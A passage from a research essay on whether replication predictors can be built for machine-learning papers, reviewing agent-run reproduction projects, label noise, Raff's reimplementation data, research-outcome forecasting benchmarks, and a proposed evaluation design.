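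*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, covering 35,908 extracted claims. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) were reproduced in full. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

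The number of independent training labels is much smaller than the total of 35,908 claims, which averages 16 per paper and 5.3 per logbook. Since a logbook typically covers about five claims, the total may count a claim again each time another team tested it. The 242 conflicts are hard to turn into an error rate because a paper with only one logbook can't produce a conflict.

About 510 papers had a falsified or contested claim, well above the 200 failures that Van Calster and colleagues suggest for checking calibration. But "contested" may only mean that two agents disagreed. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organisers re-verified every claimed falsification, and Abid reports that some were mistaken. The real ones included a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function that differed between the paper's theory and its code, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler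 that makes texts equally long. Some authors have confirmed the findings and begun corrections, which makes their papers the best negative labels in the collection.

Participants also chose which papers to reproduce. Jansen Tang, for example, lists reproductions that needed only an ordinary processor and five benchmark papers that needed no model training. The same preference for experiments that need little computing power affected the volunteers' labels.

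### What "toy" means

Each claim in a logbook could earn two points if verified, or one if labelled "toy". Hugging Face's guide for agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), defines a toy test as one at reduced scale or scope. It told agents to run a toy test only when the real setup was unavailable or infeasible, to explain what had prevented the full test, and not to present the result as a full reproduction. Many participants had little choice but to run toy tests, since the first 750 received only $20 each in computing credit, according to the guide.

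A toy verdict can give almost no information about the claim it labels. AgentSelect is a benchmark for recommending an AI agent that suits a user's request. To test it, Jude Ighomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, had a small language model attempt five problems from the MATH-500 mathematics test, and it got four right. In the logbook, all five of the paper's claims are marked as toy, and the results are called "directionally consistent" with them. One claim is that AgentSelect contains 111,179 queries and 107,721 agents. The model's answers to five mathematics problems provide no evidence about that claim, but counting the entries in the dataset would have settled it.

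The participant wrote the verdicts and the estimate of five points, and the judge may have rejected them. Still, collecting these pages automatically and coding "toy" as a weak success would produce five false labels from one irrelevant experiment. Ighomena used MATH-500 in the same way for a paper on processing long texts, so the error repeats across papers.

Negative results from small-scale retests are also ambiguous. The collection *Repro* concludes that a reported result for matching ground-level and aerial photographs "does not reproduce at reduced scale". The original claim may be wrong, or the method may need more training than it received in the retest.

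Even a claim labeled "verified" may have been tested with a slightly different experiment from the paper's. Hugging Face let agents replace a paid model with a similar open one, provided the model was not the paper's own contribution and the logbook recorded the change. Under its guide, such a swap doesn't make the result "toy". Success with a new model is arguably better evidence for the method than success in an exact rerun, but failure might mean only that the method doesn't suit the substitute.

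### SAI's audit and its cost

SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, used agents to audit all 168 papers selected for oral presentation at ICML 2026, the top 0.7% of 23,918 submissions. The agents downloaded code, models and data, ran experiments, and compared the results with each paper's claims. The Chinese outlet Jiqizhixin (机器之心) reports in *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) that 104 of the papers had public code and that SAI completed 105 reproductions.

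Press reports agree that 34 papers had more than 40% of their claims reproduced and 8 had more than 80%, but they use different totals to calculate the share of papers. Jiqizhixin uses the 105 completed reproductions, which gives 32% and 8%. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* uses the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, which gives 37% and 9%. QbitAI's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) also uses 92, so that is probably the right total.

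Two of the reports also misdescribe the threshold. Cheng's article opens with the statement that 58 of the 92 papers can't be reproduced. That figure is 92 minus 34, so it includes papers where two claims in five did reproduce. Qazinform describes the 34 papers as those with "more than two" reproduced claims, which is equivalent to more than 40% only when a paper has five, six or seven claims. If a paper has eight claims, for example, three is 37.5%.

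The audit found some errors that a rerun alone would miss. The main advantage claimed in one paper was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%. A table in another paper relied on scores from a judge model that was missing from the released code.

SAI offers an automated reviewing product, SAI Review, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human reviewers miss problems. The press accounts mention no human check of the agents' verdicts. An independent team should check a sample of these verdicts before anyone trains a predictor on them.

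SAI also estimated the cost of rerunning each paper in full at Google Cloud's public prices. The median was about $8,900, but 17 of the 105 papers would cost more than $100,000 each, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million. The average estimate is therefore at least $39,000. A precise calibration curve would need at least 400 such papers, even if half of them failed, and rerunning that many in full would cost more than $15 million.

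RECLAIM was far cheaper, at $12.21 per run and $66 per confirmed reproduction. Salunkhe and colleagues tested one small configuration per paper, excluded experiments that needed more than 96 hours on an H100 (a high-end graphics processor), and priced each H100 hour at $2. Their agents used less than a fifth of the time available. A label from these tests covers a much narrower claim than one from a full rerun.

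### How often the agent is at fault

RECLAIM divides its papers into three tiers by what their authors released. The table gives the success rate of the best agent in each tier. The other 10% of the papers checked had no experiments or relied on something the agents couldn't get.

| Tier | Released | Share of 687 papers checked | Papers tested | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and trained weights | 33% | 34 | 41% |
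| Retrain | Code and data | 44% | 33 | 27% |
| Reimplement | Data but no code | 13% | 33 | 15% |

Across all four agents, 73 of 400 attempts succeeded. A predictor trained on these outcomes would learn that an attempt is more likely to succeed when code and weights are released, but releasing them doesn't necessarily make the claim more likely to hold. The difference between the first two tiers could also be due to chance.

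The 41% comes from a tier whose authors had released everything needed, so it doesn't estimate how many papers are right. Salunkhe and colleagues used a language model to assign a main cause to each attempt. Of the 299 failures with a recorded cause, only 76 were cases where the agent ran the method faithfully and got a number outside the tolerance. The other 223 failed earlier. In 63 cases the agent rebuilt a method without checking any part of it against the paper, and in 46 it ran the wrong experiment. Some installations failed because the software didn't support the processors in the researchers' cluster.

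About three-quarters of the explained failures are therefore not evidence against the papers. The other 76 are doubtful evidence too, because nobody reproduced these papers by hand on the same machines. Salunkhe and colleagues say they can't separate agent error from seed and hardware variance in those cases.

The failures also depend on how much compute the experiment needs. Only one of 48 attempts on the papers with the largest compute budgets succeeded, and those attempts used an average of 6% of the time allowed. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that these papers are more complex to reproduce. Whatever the reason, a predictor trained on the labels would learn to give low scores to experiments that need a lot of compute.

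Stronger agents would probably do better. The benchmark left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost. A newer agent may reproduce a claim that an older one could not, so each label needs the agent's name and the date. Otherwise, improvements in the agents could look like improvements in the papers in a predictor's training data.

RECLAIM contains failures, while CORE-Bench, an earlier benchmark for agents, deliberately kept only papers whose code already ran. This is sensible for measuring agents, but it gives a predictor no examples of irreproducible papers.

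### The same agent, run again

Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, ran an agent three times on each of four papers about using machine learning to solve or discover physical equations. The agent had to rebuild each method without the authors' code. It divided each paper into targets, such as a figure or a reported error. External checks prevented it from finishing until every target had a recorded run and a comparison with the paper.

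All 12 runs finished, and all 158 targets matched. But across runs, the agent divided the same paper into different targets, matched the published numbers with different precision, and chose different rules for what counted as a match. One run could accept an error within 5% and another a curve of the right shape, and both would record "matched". Such labels are comparable only if someone fixes the list of claims and the tolerances before any agent starts, as Salunkhe and colleagues did.

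The perfect success rate is weak evidence about machine learning in general. Two of the papers introduced physics-informed neural networks and a third introduced SINDy, both well-known methods, so the agent had probably seen working versions in training.

A single agent run can be a noisy label because the same agent can reach different verdicts on the same data. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents decide whether simulated investment returns were predictable, running each agent three times on identical data. For three of the four models, all three runs agreed on 70–85% of the samples, and two runs of the same model disagreed 12–20% of the time. The fourth model, Qwen3-32B, was much less stable, with full agreement on only 15% of the samples in one condition. Reproducing an ML paper is a different task with many more steps, so these rates may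 not apply to it.

### Reading code without running it

Agents can also look for problems without running anything, which is much cheaper. The labels in *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) are complaints from people who had tried to run a paper's code. Most researchers share their code on GitHub, where users can report a problem by opening an "issue". Li and colleagues collected 7,553 issues about reproducibility from 1,149 NeurIPS and ICLR papers, hid them, and asked agents to predict them from the paper and code.

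The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, listed up to ten likely problems per paper at an average cost of $1.26. For 89.7% of the ICLR 2026 papers, at least one listed problem was related to a real complaint. The agent identified 25.4% of individual complaints exactly and 58.1% at least approximately. GPT-5.5 also judged the matches, including its own, so the scores may be slightly too high.

To measure false alarms, Li and colleagues gave agents code in which the authors had already fixed a known problem. The best agent still reported that problem for 3.5% of the papers. This test doesn't show how many of the other problems the agents listed were invented.

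GitHub issues are useful for training because they describe problems that real users met. More than half concern a "silent wrong setup", where the code runs but the experiment is not set up properly. All 1,149 papers in the dataset had at least one issue, so it contains no clean papers. Papers without issues can't fill that gap, since many of them may have no users. Popular code also attracts more complaints, so a predictor that treated issues as failures could learn to penalise popularity.

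In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues avoid this selection by applying AuditOwl, another code-reading system, to 100 randomly chosen empirical papers. AuditOwl found code for 87 of them and reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper. Most involved incomplete code or differences between the paper's description and what the code did. Only 8% of the papers had code that AuditOwl could find for every result it traced.

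Eleven ML researchers checked 120 of AuditOwl's findings and judged 1.7% to be incorrect and 10.0% to be incorrect or trivial. That makes the findings the most reliable labels in this group, though the check covers only the problems AuditOwl reported, and nobody knows how many it missed. The labels also describe the code rather than the claim, so a number in a table may be right even if the script for that table is missing.

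### A worked example of label noise

*Label noise* is the difference between recorded outcomes and the truth. As an invented example, suppose agents test 1,000 claims, of which 600 are sound, and verify 70% of the sound claims and 10% of the unsound ones.

| | Verified | Not verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 420 | 180 | 600 |
| Unsound | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Total | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |

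Of the 460 verified claims, 91% are sound. One third of the 540 unverified claims (180) are also sound, so coding "not verified" as "false" mislabels them. The apparent base rate of sound claims is then 46%, well below the true 60%.

If we know the agents' two verification rates, we can correct the base rate:

true base rate = (observed rate − false verification rate) / (true verification rate − false verification rate)

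Here this gives (0.46 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10) = 0.60. Finding those rates requires a set of claims that people have checked carefully. A few hundred would be enough to make thousands of cheaper labels much more useful.

This noise lowers a predictor's measured AUC, as it does with replication labels. When mistakes are random within the sound and unsound groups but more common in one of them, a true AUC of A becomes

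0.5 + (q₁ − q₀)(A − 0.5)

where q₁ is the share of verified claims that are sound and q₀ the share of unverified claims that are sound. With 0.91 and 0.33, a true AUC of 0.80 appears as 0.67. A perfect predictor would score only 0.79.

In practice, the mistakes won't be random. Suppose 60% of claims are sound whether or not the experiment is expensive, but agents verify only 20% of the sound claims when it is, and still verify 10% of the unsound ones. Among 1,000 expensive claims, 160 pass. Of the 840 that don't, 57% are sound, so failing verification is barely evidence against a claim. The labels would show a success rate of 16% for expensive experiments and 46% for the others. The predictor would learn a difference in soundness that doesn't exist, and more labels of the same kind would only make it more confident in that difference.

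### Errors that agents share

Repeated attempts help only if the agents make different mistakes. In the invented example, if three independent agents all fail to verify a claim, the chance that it is sound drops from 33% to about 5%. If all three fail for the same reason, it stays at 33%.

| Agents' verdicts | Chance the claim is sound if errors are independent | If errors are fully shared |
|---|---|---|
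| One verifies | 91% | 91% |
| Two verify | 99% | 91% |
| One fails to verify | 33% | 33% |
| Three fail to verify | 5% | 33% |

Real agents are probably somewhere in between. In RECLAIM, at least 58 of the 73 successful runs used the authors' main script, so an error in a script would affect every run that used it. For seven papers, a released model description or settings file contradicted the paper, and any agent that trusted the file would measure the wrong thing. Agents may also remember the authors' code from training, and Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate success where code is public.

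Short experiments can produce shared errors too. Abid describes counterexamples that appeared only late in a run, so every agent that stopped early would have wrongly confirmed the claim. Ten logbooks would then match because all ten agents made the same mistake. If the same judge evaluates every logbook, its errors can affect all the results as well.

Agreement between different kinds of test is more convincing. An agent that rebuilds the method from the paper is unlikely to repeat a bug in the original code, though it may well introduce its own. If the rebuilt version and the original code give the same result, that result is less likely to come from a coding error. The 242 papers with conflicting results are good candidates for human review, because either at least one verdict on each is wrong or the teams tested different things.

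### Recording what nobody tested

Four of the papers SAI examined relied on models that their providers had withdrawn. Nobody can rerun those experiments now, but that isn't evidence for or against the original results. A fully reproducible benchmark for one closed model could become impossible to test within months.

SAI's headline results depend on whether the count includes experiments that agents had not run, had stopped early or lacked the hardware for. The median paper had 28–30% of its claims reproduced with those experiments included and 42–50% without them. For example, a paper with ten claims, of which three reproduce, three fail and four go untested, scores 30% if untested claims count as failures and 50% if they are excluded.

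Hans and Bilionis have their agent leave a target unmatched when data, compute or details of the method are missing, and record the reason. A training set could extend this by using separate outcomes:

| Outcome | When to record it | Label for the original claim |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The original setup gave a result within the tolerance | Success |
| Contradicted | The original setup, with a checked implementation, gave a result outside the tolerance over several seeds | Failure |
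| Reduced scale | The agent tested a smaller version | None, but a label for the smaller claim |
| Attempt failed | The agent made an error, ran out of time or couldn't install the software | None |
| Not testable | The model, data or hardware was unavailable | None |

By this standard, RECLAIM's 76 faithful runs outside the tolerance would need more seeds before anyone could call the claims contradicted.

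Leaving out the unlabelled claims creates a different bias, because it removes most papers that depend on closed models or huge experiments, and the predictor then learns mostly from small experiments on open models. Recording why each label is missing lets researchers see which papers are underrepresented and pay to test some of them. For the rest, the predictor should report that it has no comparable cases, since a low score would wrongly suggest that someone had tested such claims and found them false.

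## What do predictors built on machine-learning papers show?

Models built on ML papers can predict better than chance whether an outsider will manage to rebuild a method from its description and which of two methods will do better in a results table. No published model seems to predict whether a reported gain will hold up when retested on new data. The existing work still helps in judging whether social-science predictors would transfer to ML, because it shows which features are predictive in ML and how much accuracy a model can lose when applied to a different part of the field.

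### One researcher and 255 papers

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes the 255 attempts mentioned earlier, the largest set of human reimplementations. Raff made them between 2012 and 2017, and 162 succeeded. He counted an attempt as a success if he reproduced at least 75% of the paper's claims, which left some room for judgment. For example, he accepted a claim of a 700-fold speed-up if he measured a 300-fold one.

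Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and tested each one against the outcome. Ten had a significant association, where chance alone would produce about one. Eight of the ten (all but the numbers of equations and tables per page) would remain significant after a strict correction for 26 tests.

He reproduced 72% of the papers that fully specified their hyperparameters and 38% of those that didn't specify them. The rate was 83% for mainly empirical papers and 37% for mainly theoretical ones. He reproduced none of the ten papers that needed a computing cluster. Papers whose pseudo-code was a list of terse steps summarising the algorithm did worse (40%) than papers with no pseudo-code (73%). Success had no detectable association with the year of publication, the venue, the number of authors, the presence of an appendix or the release of code.

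Raff's published counts make it possible to score simple rules on his data.

| Rule | Share of the 255 papers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Predict success if the authors released code | 55% |
| Always predict success | 64% |
| Predict success unless the paper needs a cluster | 67% |
| Predict success if the paper fully specifies hyperparameters | 69% |
| Predict success unless the paper is mainly theoretical | 72% |
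| Predict success unless readability is "low" | 82% |

These figures are slightly too high because the rules are scored on the same data they came from. Even so, "code is available" does worse than always predicting success, and its AUC is only 0.55. Gundersen and colleagues had much more success with papers that shared code, but the results don't conflict, because they ran the code and Raff didn't. Code helps someone who uses it, but in Raff's data its availability is only a weak sign that the paper's description is complete. How well the rule predicts therefore depends on whether the labels come from attempts that used the shared code.

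The best rule in the table, Raff's readability score, can't be used for prediction because nobody knows the score until they have tried to implement the paper. Raff scored each paper by how many times he had to read it before he had a nearly complete implementation, from once ("excellent") to six or more times ("low"). All 45 excellent papers reproduced, and only 14 of the 75 low ones did. A predictor that used this score would have the kind of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan describe, and so would one that used whether the authors answer questions. A language model might be able to judge readability from the text, but this would be a different feature and would need its own test.

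### What one reimplementer can't show

All 255 labels depend on one person's skills and interests. Raff attempted most of the reproductions for a software library he was writing, and he favoured methods he considered useful for it, such as nearest-neighbour algorithms and linear models. Many of the methods were well known, so he could consult lecture notes. He reproduced none of the six Bayesian papers and 27 of the 28 on deep learning, but he warns against reading much into this difference because he isn't an expert in every topic.

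He also excluded any paper whose code he had seen before he managed to reproduce it. This was a sensible way to keep the test independent, but it may have removed hard-to-reproduce papers with public code, since he would have been most tempted to look at the code for those. If so, the measured success rate for papers with code is too high, and the true link between code and success is even weaker than it appears.

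The failures mostly seem to come from how the papers described their methods. Raff didn't record why each attempt failed, but he recalls ambiguous notation, missing steps, gradients that weren't written out, and small settings that made a big difference. He rarely suspected that a result was false. A model trained on his labels would therefore learn which papers describe their methods poorly.

The sample ends in 2017, and 213 of the 255 papers needed only a desktop computer, so its base rate shouldn't be applied to papers about large language models.

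### Failed, or not finished yet?

One of Raff's successes took four and a half years of intermittent work. If he had stopped after four, the paper would have gone down as a failure. In Raff (2020), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, he therefore models how long a reproduction takes, using a method that medical researchers use for the time until a patient dies. An attempt that hasn't succeeded is *censored*, meaning that the true time is unknown but longer than the time already spent. The model is

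λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) · exp(β · x)

where λ is the rate at which papers with features x get reproduced at time t, among those not yet reproduced. λ₀ is a baseline rate shared by all papers, and the coefficients β determine how much each feature multiplies it. Excellent readability multiplied the rate by about 4.5 and low readability by about 0.27.

The data behind this are thin. Raff could work out dates for only 90 of the 162 successes, mainly from the history of his code on GitHub, and he left out the rest. He had no record of the time he spent on failures, so he assumed 218.8 days for each, the average for the successes. Using the median of 53.5 days instead gave qualitatively similar results.

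He measured accuracy by concordance, the share of pairs of papers that the model puts in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. The simple model reached 0.73 and a version built from decision trees reached 0.80, again with readability among the inputs. These scores reflect how well the models predict time less than they seem to, because more than half of the comparisons are between a paper he reproduced and one he didn't. Half of the 90 successes took no longer than the median, and each of those can be compared with all 93 failures, which gives at least 4,185 pairs. The successes form only 4,005 pairs among themselves.

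The idea of censoring is more useful than this particular model. A coding agent that runs out of its compute budget also produces a censored observation, and the organisers of agent-run reproductions can log the hours exactly, which Raff couldn't do. But survival analysis doesn't change what the label measures. Raff points out that his data can't reveal a badly tuned baseline, because he was only trying to obtain the results stated in each paper.

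### Screening for missing details

If missing details cause many of the failures, a program might find those gaps without running anything. The challenge reports in *Laying foundations to quantify the "Effort of Reproducibility"* support the premise. In the paper's analysis, missing algorithm steps and missing details of the model's architecture were among the most important reasons teams gave for difficulty, and available code was the main thing that made the work easier. However, the paper counts all 70 of its cases as successful reproductions, so a model trained on them could perhaps estimate effort but would have no failures to learn from.

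*ARA* describes the most ambitious attempt at automated screening. A language model reads a paper and draws its workflow as a graph that runs from data, through methods and experiments, to the reported figures and tables. It rates how fully the paper specifies each item, from 1 (missing) to 4 (enough detail to rebuild it). The program then combines two scores:

R = √(R_c · R_s)

R_c measures how well the paper describes the individual items, and R_s measures how well those items connect to each other, for example whether each results table can be traced back to an experiment. Because the two scores are multiplied, a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on the other.

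The paper reports that the program agreed with human assessments 61% of the time on 213 articles from ReScience C, but that figure is hard to interpret. It is more likely an average over four yes-or-no questions, one for each level, than the share of ratings that were exactly right. Random ratings would score about 62.5% on such an average. The program's ratings were off by 1.05 levels on average, so if 61% were exactly right, the rest would have to miss by about 2.7 levels on a scale where the largest possible miss is 3. The F1 score of 12.5% also suggests weak agreement. The ratings were about one level too favorable on average, possibly because some obstacles only become visible when someone tries to run the experiment.

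An earlier tool, ReproScreener, checks ML preprints for specific items they should report. *ARA* reports 44% accuracy for ReproScreener and 62% for the newer program on 50 preprints. The labels in that test record what people found in the text, not whether anyone reproduced the results, so a tool could score perfectly without being able to predict replication.

Collecting labels from several sources can also let a model predict the label by recognising the source. *Reproducibility Signals in Science* (2023) looks for signs of reproducibility in how papers are structured, using 206 reproducible papers and 99 that were not. Of these, 207 came from a repository with both outcomes. The other 98 were 64 papers with ACM badges, all labelled reproducible, and 34 retracted papers, all labelled not reproducible. For these 98 papers, about a third of the data, a model could get the label right by recognising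 where the paper came from, for instance from the layout of an ACM conference.

### What later papers say about earlier ones

Citations are another possible signal. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) found that papers that replicate are cited about as often as other papers, or more often. In ML, highly cited papers tend to share code and cite other work thoroughly. The study suggests analysing the text of the citing papers as well as counting them.

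Obadage and colleagues studied that question for ML in a 2024 case study, *Can citations tell us about a paper's reproducibility?*, which *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) cites. A citing sentence such as "we could not match the reported accuracy" is informative, but it is closer to a label than to a predictor because somebody has already tried to reproduce the result. Such sentences also appear months or years after publication, and mostly for popular papers. They could therefore be an easy way to collect labels for old papers, but a new paper has none.

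The two fields also come closest to sharing researchers here. Obadage and Rajtmajer have worked together on a benchmark for agents that replicate social-science studies, and Rajtmajer also reported on SCORE's automated systems. There is no sign that either has run a predictor trained on psychology on ML papers.

### Forecasting which idea wins

Language models can also try to predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built the first benchmark for this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. Each item gives a research goal and descriptions of two methods from the same paper, with the results removed. The label is the method that won on more benchmarks in that paper's tables. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method appeared after the model's training data ended.

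The model judges each pair twice, once in each order, and is scored correct only if it picks the right method both times. Independent coin flips would score 25%, and a random guess repeated in both orders would score 50%. GPT-4.1 scored about 51% before the training and 77% after. The trained model was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older method had won, so it wasn't simply picking the newer one.

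On 45 pairs about language processing, the system was right on 29 and the majority vote of five experts on 22, but with so few pairs the difference could easily be chance. In another test, researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each of 35 unpublished ideas, which gave 33 pairs of an idea and its baseline. The system got 21 right (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. This test is the most relevant one here because no journal or conference had selected the results.

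*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) took its 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards. The best of its trained models, which had only 8 billion parameters, reached 77.1% accuracy on language benchmarks, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without training on the task. Two choices make this test easier than real forecasting. The training and test ideas come from the same years, so the model doesn't have to predict later work from earlier work. Most leaderboards also mix results from different papers, where one method may have won because its developers had more compute or tuned it longer. Wen and colleagues avoided comparisons across papers for that reason.

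Outside language processing, the same model's score fell from 77.1% to 45.7% on 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction. The best of the other trained versions got 49.1%, only slightly above GPT-5's 46.0%. This drop is the most useful result on transfer, but the change of field probably isn't its only cause. Mule and colleagues also included near-ties in the new test, restricted it to recent papers, and had a different language model write the descriptions. Their best model scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' benchmark, which overlaps more with the training topics.

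Other tests give reasons to distrust the forecasts' stated confidence. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to forecast how a planned change would affect small ML experiments, then ran the experiments. On 24 tasks from OpenML, a public collection of datasets, outcomes fell inside the model's 80% intervals only about half the time. Giving the model an explanation of why the change should help produced no confirmed gain in accuracy. On a set of molecular tasks, such explanations made repeated forecasts agree much more closely but hardly changed their average error, so agreement between forecasts was a poor sign of accuracy.

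Language models show a similar fault in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models and human experts on 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models answered 14–26% correctly and the experts about 20%. But the experts could tell which questions they were likely to get right. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed at about 20% however confident they were. A replicability predictor outputs a probability, so its confidence needs to match its accuracy.

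### Why a predicted win is not a lasting one

Let W mean that a paper reports A beating B, and H mean that the win holds in a retest. The forecasting models estimate

P(W | descriptions of A and B)

while a replicability predictor has to estimate

P(H | W, the paper)

Every claim that reaches a replicability predictor is already a reported win, so a model that is excellent at predicting which method a paper reports as the winner may be unable to tell those claims apart. The model has also learned from results tables that include lucky seeds and weak baselines. For example, a forecaster that picked the new model in the T-DiffRec paper would be correct according to the paper's own table.

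A forecast could still help as a starting point, because surprising wins deserve more doubt and a forecast could measure how surprising a win is. Suppose a model estimates the probability that A is truly better before anyone sees the result, and the paper then reports a win from single runs. In simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues, such comparisons detected about 25% of real improvements and wrongly declared an improvement in about 10% of cases where there was none, so a reported win multiplies the odds by 2.5. If the forecast was 80%, the probability that the improvement is real rises to 91%. If it was 30%, the probability reaches only 52%.

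This works only if the model predicts what is true rather than what papers report. If researchers seldom publish tables in which their own method loses, a model trained on those tables will overestimate how often new methods win. When it gives a new method an 80% chance of winning, the true chance could be 50%. Training on experiments reported regardless of the result would avoid this, but such labels are hard to collect, as the 33 unpublished pairs show.

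### How the signals compare with those in psychology

The strongest predictors of replication in psychology have hardly been tested on ML papers. Raff's 26 features don't include p-values, margins over the baseline or the number of training runs, so his data can't show whether the best predictors found by Altmejd and colleagues also work in ML.

In psychology and economics, longer papers and papers with more authors replicated somewhat less often. Raff tested both features on 255 machine-learning papers and found that neither the number of pages (p = 0.36) nor the number of authors (p = 0.50) was associated with successful reimplementation. A sample of this size could miss a small effect, and reimplementing a method differs from testing a claim on new data. Still, this is the only direct evidence on predictors tested in both social science and machine learning.

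The features that did predict reproducibility in Raff's study, such as specified hyperparameters, describe how well a paper explains its method. The psychology models have no closely comparable inputs. A text-based predictor might pick up some of this clarity, but it would then be predicting whether a paper's method is easy to rebuild, and a clearly written paper can still compare its method with a weak baseline.

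Mule and colleagues' model, trained on more than 10,000 comparisons from language processing, lost most of its advantage in other parts of ML. A text model trained on a few hundred psychology papers will therefore probably do badly on ML papers without any ML labels. A model with a few statistical inputs might transfer better, because a margin of three standard errors means roughly the same thing in any field, even if the typical causes of failure differ.

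The easiest way to check would be to extract the margins and the number of runs from Raff's 255 papers and see whether they predict his outcomes. Outsiders can't do this with the data he released, because he removed the papers' titles to avoid shaming anyone over a single failed attempt.

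## How could one test whether the transfer works?

The direct test is to run several predictors on the same ML claims, retest the claims, and check whether training on psychology and economics data improved the predictions. The design below is a proposal.

### Five predictors on the same claims

| Predictor | What it learns from |
|---|---|
| Unchanged model | Replications in psychology and economics |
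| Corrected model | The same replications, with the odds shifted to the ML base rate |
| Combined model | The same replications and then ML labels |
| ML-only model | ML labels alone |
| Simple rule | One point each for public code, public data and at least five seeds |

Transfer has practical value only if the combined model beats both the ML-only model and the simple rule. Otherwise, either the social-science data add nothing or the simple rule makes a trained model unnecessary.

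The unchanged and corrected models have the same AUC, so researchers have to compare their Brier scores to measure how much of the error comes from the wrong base rate. To calculate a Brier score for the simple rule too, researchers can convert its points into probabilities, using the success rate at each number of points in the training data.

The combined and ML-only models should have the same inputs, algorithm and ML labels, so they differ only in the social-science data. With a random forest like the one Altmejd and colleagues used, researchers could add the social-science model's score as one more input. They should also train a control version on shuffled replication outcomes. If the control does equally well, the combined model's gain doesn't come from information about which studies replicated.

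Any advantage is probably largest when ML labels are scarce, so researchers should train both models on 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels. If the combined model with 100 labels matched the ML-only model with 250, the social-science data would have saved 150 retests.

### Keeping the outcomes out of the models

It is safest to record every prediction before anyone retests the claims. A *backtest*, in which a model predicts past outcomes without being shown them, is faster, but a language model may have been trained on those outcomes. For example, the logbooks from the ICML 2026 challenge have been public since the summer, so their verdicts could be in the training data of any model trained later.

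A model's stated knowledge cutoff is not a reliable safeguard. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date and place of a meeting between Biden and Xi on 15 November. It may have guessed, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October. Even so, Paleka and colleagues recommend treating the model's release date as the latest date of its knowledge.

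Search tools can leak information too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to pages from before December 2018, the city's virology institute still appeared prominently. They suspect that search engines use present-day knowledge to rank old pages.

Leaks are hard to detect afterwards. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore later events fails, because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent. A common check compares a model's accuracy before and after its cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reports that this check flags even models that can't have been trained on the answers, since legitimate knowledge also varies with distance from the cutoff.

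In a more direct test, Holtdirk and colleagues gave an agent a paper's reference and claim without the data and asked for the effect size. They flagged any answer within 0.05 standard deviations of the published value. An ML version could ask for the result of the retest, but this could miss a model that remembers only that the paper had problems.

I would therefore base the main result on predictions made before the retests begin, not on a backtest. Researchers could train the predictors on outcomes recorded by the end of 2026, freeze them, and score papers from a 2027 conference.

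The choice of which retests to count can also reveal outcomes. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows the question was settled by 2025 can infer that she didn't, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Similarly, if successful retests finish sooner than failed ones, counting only those finished within a month would overrepresent successes. Researchers should fix the sample and the deadline in advance and report unfinished retests separately. Some claims will probably lack outcomes. In the third round of the Center for Open Science's challenge, teams scored 46 claims but only 41 had outcomes, as Tyner reports.

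### Which papers to retest

The test papers should be a random sample of a conference's papers, because volunteers who choose which papers to test prefer cheap experiments with working code. The sample doesn't have to match the conference's mix of papers if researchers know each paper's chance of selection. Salunkhe and colleagues, for example, sampled about equally from three tiers of papers, because proportional sampling would have left only about a dozen papers without code. Their best agent reproduced 27% of the 100 papers, or about 30% after weighting each tier by its share of the conference.

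But Salunkhe and colleagues also picked the cheapest papers first within each range of compute. Weighting can't correct for this, because the more expensive papers had no chance of selection.

Papers from one research group share code, baselines and habits. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, a predictor can score well by recognising the group. Each group's papers should therefore all go in the training set or all in the test set. Grouping every pair of papers that share an author might link too many ML papers to split them, so researchers could define a group by its senior author and code repository. Mule and colleagues similarly kept each research idea in only one set, even when it appeared on several leaderboards.

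A further test should leave whole topics, such as recommender systems, out of the training data. If the combined model beats the ML-only model on those topics but not on familiar ones, the social-science data may still be useful for new areas of ML that have no labels.

If a program extracts the claims, people also need to check them. Wen and colleagues had annotators check samples of 400 examples in four rounds, and the share of mislabelled examples fell from 11% to 2.5%.

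### Five outputs or one score

The retests could answer five questions about each claim:

- Does the code run?
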